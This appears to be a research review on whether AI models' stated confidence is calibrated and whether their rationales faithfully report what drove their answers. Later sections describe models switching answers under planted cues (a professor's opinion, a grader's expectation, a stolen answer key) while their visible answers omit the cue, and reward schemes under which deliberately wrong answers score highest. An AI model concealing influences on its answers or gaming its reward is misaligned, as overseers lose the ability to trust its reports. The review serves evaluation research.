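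Michael and colleagues built a question set called LifeEval to vary only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability for any guess. Average confidence was 34.2 percent for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6 percent, and 80.5 percent for the 20-year margin, where the actual probability was 92.0 percent.

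Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity, because confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier.

LifeEval is useful for comparing models because nearly all of them guessed about equally well. All but the smallest model scored between 53.0 and 54.5 percent. The smallest scored 48.4, and the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8. Stated confidence varied much more, averaging 79.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3 and 54.1 for GPT-o3. Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence hardly changed as the task got harder, and Haiku's slope was 0.996. The average slope was 0.73 for the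 six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 50.1 percent of GPT-o3's. But memorization can't explain the whole advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, had a slope of just 0.18 even though the judge found such signs in only 0.1 percent of its responses.

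Chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5 percent in 91 percent of LifeEval answers, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models. This rounding leaves large groups of answers tied, so an inspector who sorts by confidence can't rank the answers within a group. In one set, the prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and asked only for a confidence number. About half of these answers were false. GPT-o3 averaged 54 percent confidence, close to the share that were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96 percent. Anyone who asks a model to rate answers already on file should test that task separately.

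Michael and colleagues dropped responses they couldn't parse, including 54 in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", and kept only questions that every model had answered. This cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. ConfidenceBench kept unparseable responses and gave them a fixed score. Both choices affect the results, and an auditor who drops malformed responses without reporting it may be removing the hard questions.

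### Images

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured stated confidence in vision-language models on images, video, factual questions and mathematics with diagrams. The models reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a percentage. Results for five of them on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions across many academic subjects, and MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, were:

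| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. Xuan and colleagues' calibration curves for MathVision show overconfidence across most of the range. If the same holds for MMMU-Pro, GPT-4.1's average confidence was about 97 percent on both sets, even though its accuracy was 22 points lower on one than on the other. That would be an extreme case of the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greater on harder tasks.

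o3 was only three points more accurate than o1 on MMMU-Pro, yet its ECE was a fifth as large, so accuracy alone doesn't explain its better calibration. Xuan and colleagues credit training that lets o3 and o4-mini work with the image during their reasoning. That may be right, but these were the only two models tested with that ability, both came from OpenAI, and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them. Another difference in training could have produced the same result.

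The researchers also presented the same content as a picture and as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as a formula. On mathematics, GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111 with pictures and 0.007 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's was 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. The models solved the text versions far more easily, but their confidence stayed high with pictures. A factory that measures calibration on written descriptions of brackets therefore can't assume the result holds for photos.

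Asking for confidence in two steps helped a little. The model first described the image and rated its confidence in that description, then answered the question and gave a second confidence rating. Across all the matched tasks, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL 72B's expected calibration error (ECE) on images from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7 to 57.0 percent. A calibration error of 0.365 is still too large to treat the model's stated confidence as a probability.

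#### Medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight vision-language models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on 2,012 questions about X-rays and other medical images. A third of the questions were yes-or-no and the rest were open-ended. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.243 on yes-or-no questions and 0.419 on open-ended ones. A judge model graded the open-ended answers, so grading mistakes may account for some of the 0.419.

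Rewording the request for confidence didn't reliably help. Byun and colleagues tried asking for reasoning first, warning the model that it would be punished for confident errors, asking for verbal labels such as "highly likely", and asking for three guesses with a probability for each. On open-ended questions, asking for three guesses cut InternVL3-8B's ECE from 0.353 to 0.140 but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.363 to 0.420.

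Correcting the numbers afterwards worked much better. One method, Platt scaling, takes answers whose outcome is known and fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence p into a corrected value:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·p + d))

The numbers a and d come from the fit. On questions outside the fitting sample, using them lowered the average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 for yes-or-no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 for open-ended ones. A variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin fell less, to about 0.10 for both question types.

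Platt scaling doesn't help an inspector decide which answers to recheck. Its curve always rises, so the answers stay in the same order of confidence and AUROC can't change. InternVL3-8B's AUROC on yes-or-no questions was 0.522 before and after the correction. Because that is close to chance (0.5), the best the correction can do is move every confidence score close to the model's average accuracy, as in the example of the ten brackets marked 0.9. An inspector can still use the corrected scores to estimate how many answers in a batch are wrong, provided the batch resembles the answers used to fit the curve.

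Improving the ranking requires information beyond the stated confidence. Byun and colleagues generated ten answers from the original image and ten from a slightly altered copy, and used the variation among them to estimate whether the model's answer depended on the image. Adding this estimate to stated confidence raised AUROC on open-ended questions by an average of 10.1 percentage points across the eight models. The gains on yes-or-no questions were inconsistent. The method needs twenty extra answers per question, which adds a lot of computation for a large batch.

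### The newest models tested

None of these studies covers a model released in autumn 2026. The newest models with results are from that summer, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and the findings below apply only to the models named. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

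Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the bracket example, in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Nineteen models labelled each of 198 portraits as a real photo or an AI image, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence rationale. Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. For four of the five models tested in July, stated confidence was within about five points of accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7.

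Discrimination improved less. Kim and colleagues measured it as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. For most June models the difference was within two points of zero. It was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3 for Fable 5 and 12.4 for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the best results in the study, but many wrong answers can still have higher confidence than right ones when the average difference is this size.

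Fable 5 had the lowest Brier score, 0.070, against 0.437 for Llama 4 Maverick. This mostly reflects its accuracy. It recognised all 132 AI images and 77.3 percent of the 66 real photos, or 183 of the 198 portraits. A model with that accuracy would score about 0.070 even if it stated 92 percent confidence for every portrait.

GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on portraits but overconfident on a harder task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a folder of invented financial documents and required a JSON answer with a confidence number and a list of evidence files. Sol's confidence averaged about 98, but it got only about 82 percent right. On a separate chart-reading quiz, its confidence also averaged 98 and it got 97 percent right, so an auditor who had checked only that quiz would have called the model well calibrated. The document test has just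 41 questions, each run three times, and Sánchez reports that some of its conclusions depend on how strictly the grader matches answers.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was largest on even harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It then worked on them for almost three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7 percent, but it settled only 9, or 10.3 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50 percent every time.

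The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of them closely related.

These forecasts came before any attempt at a proof, whereas a structured answer usually reports confidence in a prediction the model has already made. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.500 before solving to 0.791 after, though gains on factual recall were modest. These results are a reason to put the confidence field after the prediction in a schema, at least for models that don't reason before they fill in the fields.

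## Where the stated number comes from and what training can change

A confidence field may hold a number the model wrote, a value software computed from the model's token probabilities, or a constant the system's designer chose. The finished record looks the same in each case, so if the bracket's record contains 0.90, an auditor has to ask the developer how the system produced it. A written number may be little more than a stock phrase, a computed one depends on the formula used, and a constant is the same whatever the photo shows.

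### Computed confidence in typed decision models

A typed decision model is a language model that takes an input and a set of questions with permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer after a single pass through the network. It writes no text. Developers use such models to route requests, moderate content and decide which cases to send to a person. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested seven of these models, all run with a program called Ollama.

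Each response also has a field called "confidence". Delaunay found that Ollama computes it from the answer probabilities alone, and that the formula changed between two versions of the program. For K permitted answers with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the earlier version used

confidence = 1 + (Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

and the later version uses

confidence = (largest p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Both formulas give 0 when all answers are equally likely and 1 when one answer has all the probability. Neither gives the chance that the answer is right. If a model gave "cracked" a probability of 0.90 and "sound" 0.10, the field would contain 0.53 in the earlier version and 0.80 in the later one. An auditor who compared batches from before and after the update could easily conclude that the model had changed.

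With the later formula, sorting by confidence gives the same order as sorting by the largest probability, as long as the number of permitted answers stays the same. The order can change if a program merges answers afterwards. In Delaunay's example, three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Merging the last two produces an answer with probability 0.60, but the field still contains 0.10, which Ollama computed from the 0.40. On the one dataset that required merging, the field ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably than the merged probability did for all seven models. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated there for the five models with at least 3 billion parameters, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.025 and 0.087. An auditor who can get the probabilities should use them instead of the field.

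The answers can also depend on what else is in the request. The official documentation encourages developers to send several questions together, which saves computation. Delaunay asked a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about each of 900 inputs, first in separate requests and then in the same request. Combining the questions changed 15.2 percent of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 13.7 percent of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers. The four smallest models changed at most 0.4 percent of their answers. Adding an irrelevant question about whether the text was in English changed almost no answers, so the cause seems to be the related content of the questions rather than the longer request.

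Ordinary structured answers have the same problem. Gemma4-8B, which wrote its answers in JSON, changed 36.2 percent of its yes-or-no answers when it received the questions together in one request. An audit file should therefore include the whole request and the software version, not just the question under review. Delaunay didn't repeat the bundling tests outside Ollama, so other software may behave differently.

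### Constants set by a designer

Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS-RAG*, describe a system that answers questions about the US manual on road signs and markings. They used GPT-5.6 as a judge model and compiled a grading rationale for each of 1,050 answers. Each rationale has a confidence value, but there are only four possible values:

- 0.90 if the rationale came from an explicit note about the grade
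- 0.88 if it was a later reconstruction for an answer with full marks
- 0.82 for 18 repaired answers that GPT-5.6 reviewed
- 0.76 if it was a later reconstruction for an answer with partial marks

Azad and colleagues call these values "design constants" and warn that they are not empirical probabilities. Someone who received only the data file could still read 0.90 as a 90% chance that the grade was right, when the value actually indicates where the rationale came from.

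The system's calibration score compares confidence values with whether the final answer earned full marks, but those values come from a component that decides whether a question needs a figure. That component can be right about the figure when the answer is wrong for another reason, as Azad and colleagues also disclose. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the answering model recognises its own mistakes.

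### Stated and internal confidence in the same model

Counting the distinct values in a confidence field will often reveal a constant, but a model can also write nearly the same number every time. Qwen2-VL-2B did this in Ferdous's food-photo test, where its confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.90. Ferdous tested two models on 100 photos with four possible answers each. Each model saw every photo clean and with six kinds of damage at three strengths, and made 1,900 predictions in total.

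For internal confidence, Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the T tokens in the model's answer:

internal confidence = (1/T) Σ p(token t)

The table gives the AUROC of both signals for Qwen2-VL-2B, along with the approximate number of wrong answers behind each figure.

| Photos | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
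| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability was much better at finding errors in the first four rows, but those rows contain few errors. Ferdous calls the difference on clean photos statistically robust, although it depends on a single wrong answer. The blur and glare results are stronger evidence. In severe low light, token probability was no longer better, and its average fell by less than 6 points while accuracy fell by 77. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before a photo reaches the model. For the brackets, that would mean rejecting dark photos instead of relying on either kind of confidence to flag them.

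The prompt may partly explain why the stated number barely varied. Ferdous tried three templates on five photos and kept the one that most often produced a readable confidence value. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this template contained worked examples, and a small model may copy the numbers in them. Ferdous acknowledges that the result needs testing with other prompts. The second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number for only one of the five photos, even with its best template. Its token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96, and several were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

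### Token probabilities also depend on the prompt

The wording of the request also affects internal confidence, even though internal confidence looks more objective than a written number. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, studied models that decide whether an image, or an image with text, is unsafe. They took the probabilities of the two permitted labels at the first token and rescaled them to sum to 1. They repeated this with 15 prompts that asked for the same decision in different words.

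For the same input, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the 15 prompts, depending on the model and dataset. With a standard deviation of 0.20, one wording could easily give 0.45 and another 0.85. Inputs whose probabilities varied more across prompts were misclassified more often. The probabilities were also badly overconfident. For a middling prompt, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points in all 14 combinations of seven models and two datasets.

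Weng and colleagues found that averaging the scores from all 15 prompts, which requires no labelled data, improved log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), so lower is better. The average beat the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations. Averaging three prompts typically gave 60 percent of the improvement over a middling prompt that averaging all 15 gave.

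With labelled data, a single prompt could compete with an average of 15 prompts. Weng and colleagues chose one prompt and fitted a correction, such as Platt scaling, on one dataset. On new examples from that dataset, the corrected prompt had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.109 for the uncorrected 15-prompt average. On the other dataset, its ECE rose to 0.133, while a corrected 15-prompt average had an ECE of 0.097. A factory with labelled photos of its own brackets could use one corrected prompt, but averaging several prompts would probably be safer if the parts or the camera might change.

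Some changes in wording alter the question itself. Delaunay gave decision models notes about emergency patients and asked whether each patient required "immediate care". Tev1-4B was right 66.7 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.269, because it also answered yes for urgent patients who didn't need resuscitation. When the question specified life-saving resuscitation, accuracy rose to 88.7 percent and ECE fell to 0.070. The model had looked badly calibrated partly because the question was ambiguous.

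### Information about accuracy inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about its chance of being right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. The activations at each layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe is a simple formula that finds a direction in this space along which some quantity increases.

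Miao and Ungar had each model answer the same questions 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They trained one probe to predict this success rate from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. They then compared the directions u and v of the two probes using cosine similarity:

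cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the result means only that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence overlap about as little as random directions would. A further test with ten directions for each quantity gave average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. But the activations can move along two perpendicular directions at once, so accuracy and stated confidence could still rise and fall together across questions. Only comparing the model's stated confidence with its actual answers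 can show whether they do.

The prompt also mattered when Miao and Ungar derived the two directions another way, by subtracting average activations, for instance those for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence ones. The cosine similarity between the directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 when it asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations before the model wrote any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change in sign, and the experiment doesn't test a schema that puts confidence after the prediction.

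#### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes by adding it to the activations, a technique called steering. They computed the direction by using 11 prompt wordings to make the model express high or low confidence about the same question, then averaging the difference in activations. Adding it raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics from 64.7 to 99.0 percent, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1 percent. A direction derived from mathematics questions also shifted stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

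They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence toward it. On mathematics, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Token probability did far worse than unsteered stated confidence in this test, with an ECE of at least 0.68 for every model.

The improvement depends on the probe, so a developer with access to the activations could put the probe's estimate in the confidence field without steering. The method also rates the question in a separate run from the one that answers it, so it can identify hard questions but can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

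### A reward for honest confidence

Training can change what the model writes without any access to its activations afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

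reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating p as its confidence. If p is 0.70, stating 0.70 earns 0.49 on average and stating 0.95 earns about 0.43. The average reward for stating p is p², which grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

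The reward for correctness is essential because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that some penalties create this incentive even with the correctness reward. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence earns 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The Brier penalty is never larger than 1, so it can't outweigh the reward for being right.

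*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a version with adjustable weights:

reward = α·y + (1 − α)·[1 − (q − y)²]

Honest confidence is still best for any α below 1. But if α is below one half, a deliberately wrong answer can again score higher than an honest one. With α at 0.25, it scores 0.75, compared with about 0.69 for an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct. According to the guide, the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so developers still have to check the trained model on new data.

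#### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence number, a format close to a structured answer. The table compares this method with ordinary training, including a version that adds a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

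| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Six other datasets, AUROC | Six other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, second model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1 percent with the calibration reward and 63.0 percent without it. Token probability ranked the answers slightly better than the trained confidence but was extremely overconfident. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it is almost certain to repeat it in the answer field. This may also be why token probability did so badly on mathematics in Miao and Ungar's test.

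The calibration reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Adding the analysis to the model trained without that reward lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the model trained with the reward raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. A plausible paragraph about possible mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the stated confidence is calibrated.

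Training on mathematics lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the second model. An inspector choosing which answers to recheck would have done better with the second model, but would have had to run it on every answer.

### Later training studies

The proof shows that honest confidence and the best answer earn the highest reward, but training may not reach that point. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the combined reward lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 40.0 to 32.8 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the loss is about two problems, but accuracy also fell on a programming test, from 32.0 to 26.7 percent. The paper's own method, DCPO, optimises correctness and confidence separately. It scored 41.6 percent on AIME 2024 and reduced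 overconfidence by about as much as the combined reward did.

The combined reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared the same rewards on Qwen3-8B and found slightly higher average accuracy in mathematics with the combined reward than with the ordinary one.

Another difficulty is that models rarely write low numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, encountered this in a preregistered test of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for ten. The model was then fine-tuned to write an answer followed by its target. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the training data under the plan included only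 questions whose most common answer was right.

The training made the model worse, lowering AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could do well in training by stating 95 percent confidence every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which wasn't in the registered plan. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from a measure based on token probabilities. A control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. But accuracy still fell, to 49.7 percent, and the model almost always stated its confidence as 5 or 95 percent. It was right on 22.3 percent of the answers marked 5 percent and 77.1 percent of those marked 95. An inspector who rechecked the half of the answers marked 5 percent would find about three-quarters of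 the errors.

#### Teaching low numbers first

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness because it learns only from numbers the model actually writes. In the three models that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined, fewer than 5 percent of answers had a stated confidence below 0.5 before training. The paper proves that the training signal for each possible number is proportional to how often the model writes it:

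training signal for number i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model writes that number, and uᵢ is the number's expected reward. If 0.30 is the honest answer but the model writes it once in a thousand tries, the training signal toward 0.30 is a thousandth of the reward difference.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and that answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.80 for a right answer and 0.30 for a wrong one. The training set has equal numbers of answers for every target. The model learns confidence from all of them but copies reasoning only from the right ones, which avoids the problem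 Cacioli's filter was meant to solve.

The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics datasets and eight other datasets, were:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Ordinary reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| Calibration reward | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.312 |
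| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE for four other training methods, including DCPO. The paper reports that AUROC did not rise during training with the calibration reward alone, but its table shows a clear gain over the untrained model on the test sets. The reward can therefore improve ranking without CalibSFT, though by less than with it.

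Even the best version's calibration error was about twice as high on the other datasets as on mathematics, the subject it was trained on. Damani, Cacioli and the CalibSFT study tested only text questions, so their results don't show whether the training would help with photos.

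## Whether the rationale reports what drove the answer

Nobody has a record of a model's real reasons to compare with its rationale, so researchers test rationales indirectly. Some add a cue to the model's input and check whether the rationale mentions it. Others alter the reasoning, or the evidence it cites, and check whether the answer changes. Others test whether someone who has read the rationale can predict the model's answer to the next case. None of the tests below includes a model released in autumn 2026.

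### Planted cues

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the cue test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. When a cue influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

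Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, from general academic subjects to graduate-level science. Each model first answered without a cue. It then saw the same question with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, chosen at random. If that answer was B, the five text cues stated that:

- a Stanford professor believes the answer is B
- the model chose B in an earlier conversation
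- the question's metadata lists B in the answer key
- the automated grader expects B
- someone found B by breaking into the answer key

A sixth cue moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It caused only 186 switches and added no text for the reasoning to mention, so Young left it out of the main rates.

A case counted only if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the one the cue pointed to. The rate is then

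acknowledgment rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switches to the cue's answer

The five text cues produced 10,276 switches. According to a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

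DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's suggested reasons are blunter cues, possible updates to the hosted model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgment. An auditor therefore can't take a model's rate from one study and apply it to another task.

Whether a model acknowledges a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. In the bracket photos, the red tag is a helpful cue, because most tagged parts in the training photos really were rejects. If the same pattern holds for images, the model would be least likely to mention this kind of shortcut to an auditor.

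The cue test covers only the cues the tester thought of, and it gives no information about cases where the model would have given the cue's answer anyway. A rationale that mentions the cue may still be wrong about everything else. Some switches may have nothing to do with the cue. A model that changed its answer at random would pick the cue's answer about one time in three, and Young ran each version of a question only once.

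Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that cue tests need models that fall for cues. They expect this weakness to disappear as models improve, which would leave too few switches to study. Young's models still switched to the cue's answer in 20 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model, but the problem may be bigger with stronger models.

### What counts as acknowledging a cue

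Young scored every switch in two ways. The first method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If there was no match, three judge models voted. The second method used Claude Sonnet 4 alone to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer.

| Cue | Switches | Phrase search, then three judges | Single judge |
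|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automated grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

By the phrase search, models acknowledged the professor more than any other cue, but by the judge's count, they acknowledged the professor less than any cue except their own earlier answer. Both results could be right. If the reasoning begins, "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work it out," and then builds a scientific argument for B, the phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment. The judge may not, because the written argument doesn't rest on the professor. A reader of this reasoning would learn that the cue was there, but not that it decided the answer.

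The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the phrase search, at 98.9 percent, and seventh with the single judge, at 68.3 percent. A companion study by Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor cue, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

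Young checked the classifiers against each other, not against hand-labelled cases, so neither column in the table is the true rate. Anyone who reports such a rate should publish the exact question given to the judge and, ideally, a few hundred hand-labelled cases.

### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

These rates describe the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Users often can't see this text, and a database of structured answers may not include it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same experiment to compare the hidden reasoning with the visible answer. This time, Young ran a plain keyword search on each text separately, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a cue.

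| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answers contained a trace of the cue in about a third of the cases, but the models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a cue in none of its 819 visible answers, although 93 percent of its hidden reasoning contained a keyword. For Qwen3.5-27B, keywords appeared only in the hidden reasoning in 19.6 percent of cases.

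In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets this gap as a sign that models recognise the influence of a cue and suppress it in their answers. The gap is weaker evidence of suppression than it appears, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply that left out the cue may have left out most of the reasoning too. Asking models to state the main influences on their prediction in a rationale field might reveal more of them, but Young didn't test this.

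The keywords also include words that turn up in ordinary reasoning, such as "consistent" for the cue about an earlier answer, "evaluation" for the grader cue and "source" for the metadata cue. The hidden text typically runs to thousands of tokens, so some matches probably have nothing to do with the cue. The share of cases with keywords only in the hidden reasoning was highest, at 72.2 percent, for the cue with "consistent" on its list. For the professor cue, whose keywords are more distinctive, that share was 38.7 percent, and 58.8 percent of cases had keywords in both places.

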